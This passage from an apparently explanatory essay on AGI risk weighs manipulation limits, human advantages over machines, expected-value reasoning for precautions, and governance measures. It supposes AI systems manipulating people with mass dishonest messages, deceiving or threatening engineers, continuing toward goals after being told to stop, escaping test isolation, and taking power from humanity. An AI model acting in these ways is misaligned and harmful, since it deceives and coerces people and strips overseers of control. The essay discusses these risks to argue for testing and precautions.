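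The same limit affects manipulation. One imagined method is to emulate a person, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the person the one that worked. If brains are chaotic in the relevant way, the copy would stop matching the person in less than a second, and the method would fail. AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some stories suggest.

However, persuasion rarely requires such exact predictions. If a dishonest message fools one person in a thousand, someone who sends it to a million people will fool about a thousand of them without predicting how any particular person will respond. The sender can also see which messages work and send more of those. Continual adjustment can also make up for poor foresight in other areas. AI Impacts points out that people can influence the weather somewhat by seeding clouds, as long as they keep adjusting to what the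 weather does.

Chaos therefore rules out some elaborate plans but not simpler ones that respond to events. Someone who releases a dangerous virus doesn't need to predict its route around the world. This limit on prediction also makes safety work harder, because developers can't foresee everything an agent will do once it deals with people and other machines.

### Whether a lasting human advantage would protect people

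If people will always be better than digital computers at something important, such as responding to completely new situations, that advantage could keep us safe. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give one reason to think so, arguing that intelligence matters most for short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term leadership. In Swedish data, mayors, members of parliament and chief executives have lower cognitive ability on average than doctors, lawyers and economists. If Barak and Edelman are right, people with narrow AI advisers might be able to compete with a superintelligent machine.

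AI Impacts thinks the gap would be smaller than people often assume, but doubts it would be close to zero. Finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is itself difficult, and a more intelligent system may find better ones. The Swedish data might also reflect a trade-off with other skills that leaders need, such as charisma.

A better argument for the human advantage is that people can create new situations on purpose. If machines could only handle what resembled their training, their opponents could cut cables and keep switching to methods unlike any in that training. This might decide a long conflict. The machines would also depend on mines, factories and power stations, where unexpected things go wrong all the time.

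This defence works only if people have time to use it. A digital attack may be over in minutes, before anyone has understood what is new about it. People also need to keep the equipment and training to act. If a country has closed its manual control rooms and no longer trains operators, its citizens won't be able to restart the grid quickly, however well they improvise.

Machines that needed a human ability might also get it from humans. A system that can't repair a power station could pay an engineer to do it, or deceive or threaten one. Because it would need people, it would have a reason to keep some of them alive, which would make extinction less likely. But it wouldn't have to leave them in charge, and Carlsmith counts humanity's permanent loss of power as a catastrophe even if people survive.

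It also matters what kind of advantage people would have over computers. Even if Penrose is right about mathematical insight, that insight wouldn't help anyone stop a cyberattack. Chimpanzees are strong for their size, but their future depends largely on what people decide. Carlsmith considers such comparisons suggestive but far from conclusive, partly because people can control much about how they build AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

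### Acting while the question is open

Nobody needs to settle whether AGI is possible before deciding on precautions. Suppose a precaution helps only if AGI is possible and, in that case, prevents harm worth r times what the precaution costs. If q is the probability that AGI is impossible, the precaution is worth its cost on average when

(1 − q) × r > 1, or q < 1 − 1/r

With r = 2, a person should drop the precaution once they are more than 50% sure that AGI is impossible. The threshold rises to 90% with r = 10 and 99% with r = 100. Moderate doubts about AGI therefore count against expensive measures with modest benefits, but not against cheap measures that might prevent a disaster.

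Many precautions don't depend on q. Before releasing a system, its developers can test whether it can find security flaws unaided or help someone make a weapon, and whether it keeps working towards a goal after people tell it to stop. They can isolate agents from real networks during these tests, though the 2026 incidents showed that this is harder than the companies had assumed. Hospitals and power companies can keep staff who know how to work without the machines. These measures would be useful even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about everything, and staff who can take over would be even more useful in that case.

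Heninger notes that governments could enforce limits on leading AI systems because they need so much computing power, but that enforcement would be harder if people could build dangerous AI on a laptop. This is a particular problem with narrow systems, since a program that only designs molecules may need far less computing power than one that can do everything. For such systems, controlling the materials and equipment needed to make a weapon may be easier than controlling the software.

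Uncertainty about moral status also calls for caution in both directions. Developers could avoid training systems to claim or deny feelings, since either makes a system's reports less useful as evidence. They could also keep records of retired models instead of deleting them. This would waste little if the models feel nothing and leave room to correct a mistake if they do.

The impossibility arguments should matter most for measures that only the risk of an AGI takeover would justify, such as a long worldwide halt to all large training runs. Even here, a government has an option between a permanent ban and no limits, which is to write a rule that takes effect when a system shows a specified dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether machines will ever be generally intelligent can still agree on how to test for that ability.
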